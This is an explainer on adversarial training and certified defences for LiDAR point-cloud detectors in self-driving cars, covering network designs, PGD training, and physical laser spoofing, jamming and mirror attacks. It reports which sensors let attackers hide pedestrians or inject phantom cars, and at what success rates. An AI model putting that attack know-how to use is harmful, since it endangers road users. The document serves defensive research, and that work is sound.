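# Adversarial robustness training for LiDAR and point-cloud perception

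## How networks read point clouds and how adversarial training works

Adversarial robustness training for LiDAR perception means training neural networks on deliberately manipulated 3D scans, so that they still find cars, cyclists and pedestrians when someone tampers with the sensor or its data. Many self-driving vehicles carry a LiDAR (light detection and ranging) laser scanner, and neural networks turn its scans into a list of nearby objects. In 2013 researchers found that small, carefully chosen changes to a photograph can make a network misidentify what it shows. Networks that read 3D points have the same weakness, which an attacker could use to hide a real car from the vehicle or make the vehicle brake for a car that does not exist. Adversarial training, the best-tested defence, comes from image recognition, where every input is a full grid of pixels. Laser scans are structured differently,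 which affects both the attacks and the defence.

### From laser pulse to point cloud

A LiDAR fires short laser pulses and times their echoes. Half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance $r$ to the reflecting surface. Together with the horizontal angle $\varphi$ and the vertical angle $\vartheta$ of the beam, this fixes one point in space:

$$x = r\cos\vartheta\cos\varphi,\quad y = r\cos\vartheta\sin\varphi,\quad z = r\sin\vartheta.$$

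Each recorded echo is called a return, and the points from one sweep form the point cloud. A pulse that partly hits the edge of an object can produce several returns. The dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo includes the first two returns from each pulse and the strength of each (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019, *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*).

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical sensor, a spinning unit with 32 beams that sweeps the full circle 20 times a second and measures distance to within about 2 centimetres. Because the beams fan out, distant objects return far fewer points. In this dataset, an object 3 metres away can have 12,000 points, while one 80 metres away has about 100 at most. An attacker therefore needs far fewer false or missing returns to change how a distant object appears, although the sensor's beams, timing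 and line of sight limit which returns can change.

### One object or a whole road scene

Research on point clouds deals with two different tasks, classification and detection. A classifier receives the points of a single object, typically about a thousand, and picks one label from a fixed list. A detector receives the whole scan, about 100,000 points, and has to find every object in it. For each object it gives a class, a confidence score and a 3D box defined by seven numbers: three for the centre, three for the size and one for the heading.

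An attack on a classifier can only cause a wrong label, but an attack on a detector can also make it miss an object, put a box in the wrong place or report an object in empty space. The detector's training loss, the number that training reduces, therefore combines classification errors and box errors, and an attacker can target either.

### Reading points: PointNet, voxels and pillars

Points come in no particular order. A network that takes 1,024 of them should give the same answer whichever way a program lists them. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, solved this with a design that most later work builds on:

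$$f(\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}) \approx \gamma\Big(\max_{i=1,\dots,n} h(x_i)\Big).$$

Here $h$ is a small network that turns the three coordinates of one point into $K$ numbers, called features, using the same weights for every point. In the standard version, $K$ is 1,024. Max pooling then takes the maximum of each feature over all points, and a second network $\gamma$ turns the $K$ maxima into class scores. Reordering the points leaves the maxima, and therefore the class scores, unchanged.

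At most $K$ points can supply a maximum, and only these "critical points" affect the output. Qi and colleagues proved that the output stays the same if the critical points survive and no added point exceeds any of the maxima. In their tests, randomly removing half the points lowered accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points. An attacker, however, can target the critical points. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, shifted points along the network's gradients by at most 0.05 per coordinate in clouds that span −1 to 1. This reduced an ordinary PointNet's accuracy from 88.3% to 1.3%.

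Running PointNet on a full road scan takes a lot of memory and computation. *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017) therefore divides the space into small boxes called voxels. For car detection, each voxel is 20 by 20 centimetres and 40 centimetres high, which gives about 1.4 million voxels, of which more than 90% are typically empty. The network keeps up to 35 points in each occupied voxel and condenses them into one list of features, much as PointNet does. 3D convolutions then combine neighbouring voxels, and a final stage scores candidate bounding boxes.

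3D convolutions limit VoxelNet to 4.4 scans a second. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) drops the vertical division and sorts the points into columns, or pillars, each standing on a square of 16 by 16 centimetres. Each point is described by nine numbers (its coordinates, its reflectance, and its offsets from the mean of the pillar's points and from the pillar's centre). A small network processes each point, and taking the maximum over the points in a pillar gives 64 features for that pillar. Laid out on the ground plane, the pillars form a kind of image that ordinary 2D convolutions can process, and the method handles 62 scans a second.

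Other detectors work on the raw points without a grid, and some combine both approaches. The choice affects gradient-based attacks. Many current voxel detectors average the points in each voxel, and Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) point out in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* that all points in such a voxel then receive the same gradient. The attacker cannot tailor a shift to each point, and the gradient does not predict the effect of moving a point into the next voxel.

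The networks in robustness studies are also smaller than the latest ones. The eight detectors that Zhang and colleagues attacked have between 2.6 and 64 million parameters. *STELLAR* (2026) covers 3D detectors with up to 500 million parameters and more than 50 million driving examples. Results from the smaller networks may not hold at that scale.

### What an attacker can change and know

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) distinguishes three basic changes to a point cloud: moving existing points (point shift), inserting new ones (point addition), and deleting existing ones (point removal). Spoofing means manipulating the sensor itself, usually with laser light, so that it records false returns or misses real ones. When spoofed points cause a detector to report an object where none exists, the reported object is called a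 phantom object.

The gradient of the loss gives the attacker a direction in which to shift each point. Removing a point involves no direction, so Zhang and colleagues rank the points by gradient size, delete the top few and rank the rest again. To add points, they place new ones where the gradients are largest and then shift only those.

Studies limit the attacker with a budget, usually written $\varepsilon$, which they define in different ways. In their PointNet experiments, Sun and colleagues let each coordinate move by up to 0.05 in a normalised cloud, so a point can travel up to 0.087 diagonally. Scaled to a car four metres long, 0.05 is roughly 10 centimetres. Zhang and colleagues instead cap the straight-line distance, at values from 0.5 to 10 centimetres. When the number of points changes, researchers often use the Chamfer distance, which adds up the distances from each point to its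 nearest neighbour in the other cloud.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attack uses the network's weights, while a black-box attack works without them, for instance by attacking a substitute network and hoping that the result also fools the target. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but only 50.0% under a seven-step white-box attack. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack was prepared on an independently trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when it was prepared on a copy with ordinary training.

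An adaptive attack takes the whole defence into account. DUP-Net, a defence for point-cloud classifiers, removes outlying points and then adds points to refill the cloud before classification. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy was 84.5% under an attack designed against the classifier alone, but 0.0% under one designed against the full chain, though the second attack made changes about twice as large. Success against non-adaptive attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

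### How studies keep score

The usual score for classifiers is accuracy under attack, the share of attacked clouds that still get the right label. Attack success rate measures how often attacks succeed, but success can mean causing any wrong label, causing a particular wrong label, making a detector miss a real car, or making it detect a car that isn't there, so two rates are comparable only if they use the same definition.

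The common test of whether a detector's predicted box counts as correct is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. A box four metres long that sits one metre too far forward has an IoU of 3/5, or 0.6. The same error leaves no overlap for pedestrians, which is one reason Caesar and colleagues instead match boxes by the distance between their centres, at thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

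Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Plotting precision against recall for every confidence threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, times 100, is the average precision. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this score over the object classes. Zhang and colleagues report an mAP ratio, which is the mAP under attack divided by the clean mAP. A fall from 80 to 40 gives the same ratio as a fall from 40 to 20, so the clean mAP should always be reported with the ratio.

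### Adversarial training, step by step

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss $L$ small on the training examples. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside this problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

$S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For each input $x$ with correct label $y$, the inner maximization finds the allowed change $\delta$ that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimization finds weights that keep the loss low under that change. Recent work such as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses this formula.

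Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack in small steps. With shifted points, one round of training runs as follows:

1. **Random start.** The program moves every coordinate by a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
2. **Gradient step.** It computes how the loss changes with each coordinate and moves each one by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss: $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)$.
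3. **Projection.** It cuts any shift that exceeds the budget back to $\pm\varepsilon$, then returns to step 2 until it has taken $K$ steps.
4. **Weight update.** It holds the attacked cloud fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it, with the original label as the right answer.

Sun and colleagues trained PointNet this way with seven steps of about 0.007 and a budget of 0.05. They tested it with 200 steps, because a network can resist the short attack it trained on and still give way to a longer one. Step 4 has some mathematical backing. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the worst-case input also lowers the worst-case loss, though Mądry and colleagues concede that real networks do not strictly meet its conditions. (With PointNet there is a further complication, since max pooling passes each feature's gradient back to a single point.)

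If the loss were small for every change in $S$, no allowed attack could succeed. PGD finds only approximate maxima, so a good test result is evidence of robustness but does not prove it. Low loss within $S$ also does not guarantee robustness to changes outside $S$. This limit matters more for point clouds than for images, because $S$ may include small shifts but not added or removed points.

The extra computation in adversarial training comes from the inner loop. Each PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, about as much work as a normal weight update, so training with $K$ steps takes roughly $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reported that seven-step training on CIFAR-10 took 5,418 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training. Seven-step training raised accuracy under a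 20-step attack from zero to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.0% to 87.3%. The paper's own method uses each backward pass to update both the attack and the weights, and it reached similar robustness in 785 minutes.

Training with a single large attack step saves computation, but it can fail badly. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained one network with single-step attacks that started from the unchanged image. Its accuracy was 85.2% on clean images and 0.0% under PGD. A random start raised accuracy under PGD to 44.0%, but too large a step brought it back to zero. These results are relevant to road scenes because Zhang and colleagues used one attack step per training example there to save time.

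### Datasets and the perception stack

Most of the experiments use one of four datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Points per cloud |
|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | 12,311 computer-drawn models of single objects in 40 classes | usually 1,024 |
| KITTI | 7,481 training and 7,518 test scans from Karlsruhe, one 64-beam LiDAR | about 120,000 |
| nuScenes | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, one 32-beam LiDAR | about 34,000 |
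| Waymo Open | 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds from three US areas, five LiDARs | about 177,000 |

ModelNet40 contains no sensor data. Its points cover the whole surface of an object, including the far side, which a LiDAR could not scan. The other three contain real scans, and *OmniScene* (2025) still treats nuScenes as a standard benchmark for perception, prediction and planning.

In a vehicle, the detector is one part of a perception stack. Sensor fusion combines the LiDAR data with camera and often radar data, either before or after detection. A tracker links the boxes from successive scans, estimates how each object moves and passes the result to the planner, which decides how to drive. The other stages could weaken an attack. A camera may show an empty road where the LiDAR reports a car, and a tracker may ignore a box that appears in only one scan. But a tracker could also prolong an attack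 by continuing to track a phantom car after the spoofing has stopped. Accuracy under attack and mAP measure how one network performs on recorded data, so they do not show whether gains in robustness carry over to the whole stack and to the way the vehicle drives.

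## Which changes to a scan an attacker can physically make

Adversarial training prepares a network only for the changes in the allowed set $S$, so that set should match what an attacker can do to a real sensor. Security researchers have measured this since 2015 by attacking commercial LiDARs, first in the lab and more recently on a closed test road. Their results show how many points an attacker can add to a scan, how accurately the attacker can place them, how much of the scan the attacker can erase, and which sensors resist these attacks.

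### Injecting points

A spoofing laser sends pulses into the sensor, which records them as echoes. The sensor's beam fixes the direction of each point, so the attacker can change only its distance. Delaying a pulse by one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres.

Early attacks produced about ten false points per scan. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) used up to 200 on the VLP-16, a spinning 16-beam sensor that became the standard target. The spoofing benchmark *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) puts the structured phantom from that paper at 140 points. *PLA-LiDAR* (2023) reached about 4,200. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) used better optics and electronics to inject 6,100 to 8,000 points into a VLP-16, across a sector more than 80 degrees wide.

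A few dozen spoofed points do not look like a car. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that a real car seven metres away returned many more points, over a much wider angle, than the spoofers of the time could produce, and that replaying the spoofers' traces never caused a detection. Attackers had to search for small patterns that exploited a weakness in the network. The later spoofers can copy the whole shape of a car just ahead, which returns about 2,000 points across 15 degrees. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues point out that this also undermines defences that recognise a phantom because it has too few points.

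*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used electromagnetic interference instead of light to inject more than 16,000 points into a VLP-16. The paper put the best laser attack at under 3,000 points at the same rotation speed, so its count is not directly comparable with the 6,000 to 8,000 above. The interference also caused range errors of up to 10 centimetres, hid an object from five metres away, and switched off two of the sensors until someone restarted them.

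Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues also measured how precisely they could place points on the VLP-16. Individual points missed their intended distance by about 10 centimetres (one standard deviation), and the whole pattern jumped back and forth by about 35 centimetres from scan to scan.

### What newer sensors stop

Some features that makers added to newer LiDARs to prevent interference between neighbouring sensors also hinder spoofing. Some sensors randomly vary the timing of each shot, so an attacker cannot predict it. Others use pulse fingerprinting, sending pulses in pairs with a varying gap and rejecting echoes with the wrong gap. Firing several lasers at once also gives some protection, because the spoofer's wide beam reaches all the receivers together. On the VLP-32c, which fires two at a time, false points always came in pairs at the same distance.

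Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues compared seven sensors, five of which appear below. The last column gives the share of real points that disappeared from the attacked sector when the researchers flooded the sensor with pulses. The attack does not require knowing the sensor's timing.

| Sensor | Protective feature | False points injected | Real points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none | 6,523, in a chosen shape | 78% |
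| VLP-32c | two lasers fire at once | 9,711, in pairs | 72% |
| Helios | random timing | 3,203, scattered | 25% |
| Horizon | random timing | 19,182, scattered | 80% |
| XT32 | pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 2% |

The Helios had a low removal rate because its field of view is very tall. Near the centre, its rate was similar to those of the other sensors. Another sensor, the OS1-32, recorded only 28 false points, but the researchers had no laser at its wavelength, so this result doesn't prove that the sensor is protected.

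The VLP-16 was the only sensor tested on which injected points could form a chosen shape, though most earlier studies had assumed that attackers could do this in general. Random timing moves each false point along its beam, by a standard deviation of 1.5 metres on the Helios and by up to 45 metres on the Horizon, so even a large number of injected points may not form an object.

The researchers simulated phantom cars up to 14 metres ahead in a KITTI scene and counted any detection that overlapped the phantom as a success. Five detectors trained on KITTI reported the phantom in 80 to 100% of cases without random timing. With random timing, their averages fell to between 16 and 34%. The training data mattered at least as much as random timing. A PointPillars network trained on nuScenes still reported the phantom every time, compared with 16% for one trained on Waymo data. The nuScenes version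 can find a car from only ten points, so it is hard to fool by removing points but easily fooled when an attacker adds them.

Fingerprinting protects better against removal than against injection. When only about 100 points of a phantom car got through, the success rate fell by 3% on average. Removing about 100 real points leaves most of a nearby car's points in place, and removal attacks succeeded 63% less often than on the VLP-16. A more complex fingerprint would need more pulses, and eye safety limits their total power. With $N$ pulses per measurement, each gets $1/N$ of the power and the sensor's range falls by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{N}$, so going from one pulse to four would halve the range.

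### Removing real objects

When an attacker floods a sector with pulses, the points there scatter to random distances or vanish. In an outdoor test by Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, PointPillars stopped detecting five real cars for more than ten seconds. In their driving simulations, a vehicle approached a stationary car at 40 km/h. The vehicle crashed in all ten runs with the VLP-16, VLP-32c and Helios lidars when the removal began 18 metres or more from the car. It never crashed with the XT32, probably because the tracker kept following the car through the few scans in which it was missing.

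In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues largely overcame fingerprinting by concentrating the attack on one sector (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*). The table shows the share of points they removed from two sensors that use fingerprinting, by sector width.

| Sector width | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT128 | 97% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 90% |
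| XT32 | 97% | 96% | 78% | 58% | 47% | 38% |

In the indoor tests, the sensors were stationary and close to the spoofer. The XT32 requires a more intense attack, which overheats the laser if sustained over a wide sector. *ATLAS* uses only the AT128 rates, so its simulations overstate removal for a sensor like the XT32 at widths of 30 degrees or more. Attackers seldom need a sector that wide, because at least 95% of KITTI objects more than six metres away fit into one 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. Outdoors, the attack hid a real car 12 metres from an XT32 in 98% of scans over 15 seconds.

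### Attacks on a moving vehicle

Earlier spoofing tests used speeds of at most 5 km/h and distances of at most 15 metres. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues had a person drive a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, at six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. Their spoofer tracked the sensor from up to 110 metres away.

With a Livox Horizon, which has random timing but no fingerprinting, the attack at 60 km/h hid the pedestrian in every scan between 30 and 70 metres, 96% of scans between 20 and 30 metres, and 85% of scans under 20 metres. Speed made little difference. Between 20 and 30 metres, the success rate was 96 to 100% at all six speeds. The detector seems to have missed the pedestrian reliably only once about 95% of the points were gone.

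The results for the AT128 are harder to interpret. At 60 km/h the attack succeeded in all scans beyond 40 metres, in 87% between 30 and 40 metres, and in 50% between 20 and 30. The researchers attribute the drop to scans in which the spoofer didn't fire, because it fires only after picking up light from the sensor and sometimes picks up none. But even without an attack, the detector missed the pedestrian in 51% of scans between 20 and 30 metres, so the 50% success rate at that range is not evidence that the attack worked.

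The same team injected a phantom wall into the scans of a VLP-32c, whose firing pattern is predictable. At 60 km/h, the wall averaged 1,016 points across about 10 degrees when it was 20 to 30 metres ahead, but only 248 points at 50 to 60 metres. Braking from 60 km/h takes about 20 metres, so the team infers that a self-driving car would have to brake hard, although no automated system was driving in the test.

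In a separate test at 15 km/h, a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system, did stop in front of a phantom wall and stayed stopped until the attack ended. In a removal test at 5 km/h, it hit an inflatable car, whereas without the attack it stopped seven metres away. Autoware detected objects in these tests by grouping neighbouring points, without a trained network. The tests show that spoofing can change how a vehicle drives, but not how a neural detector in the same vehicle would have responded.

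### Mirrors

An attacker can also redirect the sensor's own light. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, set up flat mirrors costing about 60 dollars in total near a vehicle with a 128-beam Ouster sensor. To hide a traffic cone, they tilted a mirror so that the beams never reached it. To create a phantom, they angled the mirror so that beams bounced onto another surface and came back the same way. The sensor's calculation assumes a straight path, so the recorded distance is

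$$r = d_{LM} + d_{MS},$$

where $d_{LM}$ covers the stretch between sensor and mirror, and $d_{MS}$ the stretch from there to the surface. If the mirror is 10 metres away and the surface 3 metres from the mirror, the point appears 13 metres out, behind the mirror. Such phantoms led a test vehicle running Autoware to make an emergency stop.

Random timing and pulse fingerprinting cannot reject echoes from a mirror, because the mirror reflects the sensor's own pulses. But geometry limits the attack. A mirror 60 centimetres wide that squarely faces a sensor 10 metres away covers only 3.4 degrees of the sensor's view, and a tilted one covers less. A phantom also appears only while the vehicle is where the mirror lines up with the reflected surface.

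### Recovering a jammed scan

Flooding a sensor with pulses ruins the point cloud, but the real echoes still reach the receiver. For each shot, the sensor records a full waveform, the intensity of the incoming light over the whole listening time, but it normally keeps only the peak. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole waveform. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so all receivers listening at the same moment record its pulses in the same pattern, while real echoes differ between receivers. A neural network separates background, real echoes and attack pulses. The method then deletes the attack pulses and takes the highest remaining peak.

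Yoshida and colleagues trained the network on simulated waveforms and tested it on a production-ready sensor under real attack. The network recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the sensor was still and 73% when it was moving. Simply subtracting the pattern that the receivers share worked much worse.

The method needs a sensor that outputs full waveforms. With 32 beams, 1,800 horizontal directions and 800 time steps, one scan contains 46 million values, compared with at most 57,600 points if each beam yields one return per direction. The method also doesn't defend against mirrors, because their echoes are genuine.

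### The constraints as formulas

These measurements translate into a few rules that a training attack should obey. The most basic is that every point lies on a beam:

$$x_i = r_i\,u_i.$$

Here $r_i$ is the range and $u_i$ the beam's direction, set by the angles $\varphi_i$ and $\vartheta_i$, which come from a fixed grid. For the main Waymo sensor, *ATLAS* uses 2,651 horizontal steps of 0.1358 degrees and 64 beams stacked vertically. An attacker who changes the timing of an echo changes $r_i$ and leaves $u_i$ alone, so a real point shift runs along the beam:

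$$x_i' = x_i + \delta_i\,u_i,\qquad \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,\Delta t_i,$$

with $c$ the speed of light and $\Delta t_i$ the change in arrival time. In their simulated phantoms, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues make $\delta_i$ the sum of three errors: one drawn separately for each point (10 centimetres), one shared by all points in the scan (35 centimetres) and one for the sensor's random timing. An earlier simulation had instead let points drift forwards, sideways and upwards by amounts that its creators had guessed. Detectors reported the phantom less often under those errors than under the measured ones, so a wrong constraint made the detectors look safer than they were.

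Solid objects block light, which gives a rule for inserting a phantom. If its surface crosses beam $i$ at range $s_i$, the beam should afterwards return

$$r_i' = \min(r_i,\ s_i).$$

*ATLAS* applies this rule to each beam, discarding phantom points behind real surfaces and deleting real points behind the phantom. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* allows at most one point per beam. Waymo's sensors can record two returns per beam, and *ATLAS* keeps a real point behind the phantom as a second return with a probability of 1%. Keeping the nearest point is a cautious rule, because a sensor can also record a strong false pulse instead of a weaker echo from a nearer surface. This happens in jamming, where points can end up behind the object they came from.

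Removal affects a whole sector. With the attack aimed at direction $(\varphi^*, \vartheta^*)$, the points at risk are

$$A = \Big\{\, i : |\varphi_i - \varphi^*| \le \tfrac{\alpha}{2},\ \ |\vartheta_i - \vartheta^*| \le \tfrac{\beta}{2} \Big\},$$

where the width $\alpha$ varies, the height $\beta$ is 16 degrees, and the horizontal difference wraps around at 360 degrees. If the attack fires in a given scan, each point in $A$ disappears with the probability measured for that width. If it misses, all of them stay. Randomly deleting points across the scan, a common way to imitate missing data, produces neither the empty sector nor the sudden changes between scans.

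### Counting the points of a phantom car

At 20 metres, beams spaced 0.1358 degrees apart are 4.7 centimetres apart. A training attack that shifts a point sideways by 10 centimetres at that distance moves it about two beams over, to a direction that usually already has a return, and leaves the original beam without one. An attacker cannot produce this change by delaying an echo.

The same spacing shows how many points a convincing phantom needs. A car 1.8 metres wide, seen from behind at 15 metres, spans 6.9 degrees, or about 50 columns of beams. The sensor's 64 beams cover about 20 degrees vertically, roughly 0.32 degrees apiece, so a rear 1.5 metres high crosses about 18 of them:

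$$50 \times 18 = 900 \text{ points.}$$

This is an upper estimate because windows return little light. Doubling the distance halves both the rows and the columns, which leaves about 225 points at 30 metres. At 7 metres the phantom would need more than 4,000 points.

The 140 points injected in 2020 are only a sixth of what the car returns at 15 metres, but they are enough for a complete car at about 38 metres. The 4,200 points in *PLA-LiDAR* are enough for more than four cars at 15 metres, and the 16,000 in *PhantomLiDAR* are enough for about 17. Even the phantom wall at 60 km/h, with just over 1,000 points, had enough for one.

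However, these comparisons mix sensors. The VLP-16 has 16 beams about two degrees apart, and the point counts reported by Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues imply columns roughly 0.2 degrees wide. The same car at 15 metres returns only about 100 points on the VLP-16, so 140 points were enough for a full phantom car on that sensor. Angles are more comparable across sensors than point counts. On the VLP-16, laser spoofing filled nearly every beam across more than 80 degrees, whereas a car at 15 metres spans seven degrees. A training attack should therefore include complete cars if the sensor's timing is predictable. If the timing is random, the attack should scatter the points along their beams by the measured error.

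### Comparison with the usual budget

The usual budget $\varepsilon$ lets every point move in any direction within a small ball, whose radius was at most 10 centimetres in the road-scene experiments of Zhang, Hou and Yuan. An attacker who alters echo times can move a point only along the laser beam. For a shift in a random direction, on average two thirds of the squared length comes from movement perpendicular to the beam, which this attacker cannot produce.

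Some of the overlap is useful. The range errors of up to 10 centimetres that Jin and colleagues caused fit inside the largest ball, and a network trained on shifts in all directions has also seen shifts along the beam. But it spends part of its capacity on impossible inputs, which may cost clean accuracy for no gain in safety. PGD is easy to restrict to the beam. The program takes the gradient with respect to range and updates only that number,

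$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(u_i^{\top}\nabla_{x_i} L\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is now the step size, and then cuts the total change back to the budget as before.

The more serious changes fall outside the perturbation ball. A spoofed pattern jitters by 35 centimetres from scan to scan, more than three times the ball's largest radius. Jamming moves points by tens of metres. A phantom car adds hundreds of points in a plausible arrangement, and a removal attack deletes nearly every point in a sector 5.3 metres wide at a distance of 15 metres. Small shifts of existing points cannot produce any of these scans.

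An attack that obeys the beam constraints can still target the network's weaknesses. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) divided the space around KITTI cars into sectors one degree wide and removed or shifted points along their beams, starting with the sectors that most influenced the detector. PointPillars missed every targeted car after changes to 30 sectors, compared with 50 when the sectors were chosen at random. The experiment was digital, and nobody has yet demonstrated a spoofer with such fine control on a road. Still, the result suggests that training should include partial removals where they do the most damage, as well as sectors centred on the car. Gradients are little help in finding the most damaging changes, because deleting a sector or inserting a car is a discrete change. Training would instead have to try several sectors or recorded phantoms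 and keep the one with the highest loss.

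## What can be proved about added, removed and changed points

A training attack that tries several sectors or phantoms can miss the worst one, just as PGD can. A certificate closes this gap for one input at a time. It is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the network's answer. For point clouds, the limit is usually a number of points $t$. If $P$ is the original cloud and $P'$ the attacked one, the size of the change is

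$$d(P,P') = \max(|P|,|P'|) - |P\cap P'|,$$

so adding, removing or moving a point counts as one change. The attacker may know everything about the network and may put new points anywhere.

Certified accuracy at $t$ is the share of test clouds that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof covers at least $t$ changes. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of that size, including attacks not yet invented.

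### Splitting the cloud and counting votes

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, showed how to turn any point-cloud classifier into one with such a guarantee. The method has three steps:

1. The program writes a point's coordinates as a string and applies MD5, a standard hash function, which turns the string into a large and practically random number. The remainder after division by $m$ decides which of $m$ groups the point joins. This splits the cloud into sub-clouds that share no points.
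2. The classifier labels every sub-cloud that contains at least one point.
3. The label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the one that comes first in the class list wins.

The guarantee depends on the hash using only the point's own coordinates. If the program assigned points to groups by their position in a list, one inserted point could push all later points into different groups. With the hash, adding or removing a point affects only one group and so changes at most one vote. A modified point can leave one group and enter another, so it can change up to two votes. The maximum number of votes that one point can change is $\tau$, which is 1 for addition or removal and 2 for modification or any mix of the three.

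In the worst case, every affected vote moves from the winner $y$ to a rival $l$. If $M_y$ and $M_l$ are their votes before the attack, then after $t$ changes the winner still has at least $M_y - \tau t$ and the rival has at most $M_l + \tau t$. The winner is safe as long as

$$M_y - \tau t \;\ge\; M_l + \tau t + \mathbb{1}[y > l],$$

where the last term is 1 if the rival comes first in the class list and would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. Solving for $t$ and rounding down gives the theorem:

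$$t = \left\lfloor \frac{M_y - \max_{l\neq y}\big(M_l + \mathbb{1}[y>l]\big)}{2\tau} \right\rfloor.$$

Suppose that 260 of 400 sub-clouds vote for "desk", 100 for "table" and 40 for other labels. Adding 80 points can at worst shift 80 votes from "desk" to "table", leaving each with 180. If "desk" comes first in the list of labels, it wins the tie, and the certificate covers 80 added or removed points, or 40 modified ones. If "table" comes first, it wins the tie, and the certificate covers only 79 added or removed points, or 39 modified ones.

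Zhang, Jia and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve on this number without knowing more about the classifier, because for any cloud they can construct a classifier that one more change would fool. A real network may withstand more changes.

### Random samples instead of fixed groups

An earlier method, by Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, also takes a vote, but over random samples that can overlap. Each sample contains $k$ of the cloud's $n$ points. If an attacker modifies $r$ points, the probability that a sample contains none of them is $\binom{n-r}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Only the other samples can change their votes, so the answer is safe if

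$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} < \frac{p_y - p_e}{2},$$

where $p_y$ and $p_e$ are the shares of samples that vote for the winner and the runner-up. With 16 points per sample, 2,048 in the cloud and 30 modified, about 79% of samples are clean. The winner then needs a lead of more than 42 percentage points.

There are too many possible samples to classify them all, so Liu and colleagues estimate the shares from 10,000 random ones. They set the error probability to 0.01%, so up to one certificate in 10,000 may be wrong. If a certificate is wrong, an attack within the stated limit might succeed, though the label may still be correct. A system that classifies ten objects ten times a second would make 10,000 classifications in 100 seconds.

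PointCert has no such error probability and needs only 400 classifications per cloud, which took less than 0.51 seconds. That is still slow for driving, because the sensor used for nuScenes completes about ten sweeps in that time.

### Certified accuracy and training on sub-clouds

Both teams tested their methods on ModelNet40, with different cloud sizes.

| Method | Points per cloud | Change | Certified accuracy |
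|---|---|---|---|
| PointGuard | 2,048 | 30 modified | 69.7% |
| PointGuard | 2,048 | 50 removed | 73.4% |
| PointGuard | 2,048 | 100 removed | 64.3% |
| PointGuard | 2,048 | 150 removed | 53.5% |
| PointCert | 10,000 | 50 changed in any way | 79% |

Liu and colleagues reduced an ordinary PointNet's accuracy to 0% by modifying 30 points. On the larger clouds, Zhang, Jia and colleagues found that adding or modifying a single point could substantially lower an undefended network's accuracy. Their attack could place that point at any distance from the object.

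In PointCert's comparison of the two methods, PointGuard's certified accuracy was zero at 50 changed points. This follows from the sample size, which was set to 256 points so that both methods had similar accuracy without an attack. With 50 of 10,000 points modified, only about 27% of such samples are clean, and PointGuard's formula requires more than half to be clean, whatever the classifier. Smaller samples let PointGuard tolerate more changes but made it much less accurate on clean clouds. PointCert's parameter $m$ involves the same trade-off, because more groups mean more votes but each vote uses fewer points.

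With 10,000 points and 400 groups, a sub-cloud has 25 points on average. A network trained on complete objects is poor at recognising such small sub-clouds, so both teams trained theirs on sub-clouds. Liu and colleagues drew a new random sample from every training cloud in a batch. Zhang, Jia and colleagues split each training cloud with the same hash and gave every piece the label of the whole object. In both studies, this training made more of the votes correct and so raised certified accuracy. In the example above, if training moved 40 votes from "table" to "desk", the vote would be 300 to 60 and the certificate would grow from 80 added points to 120.

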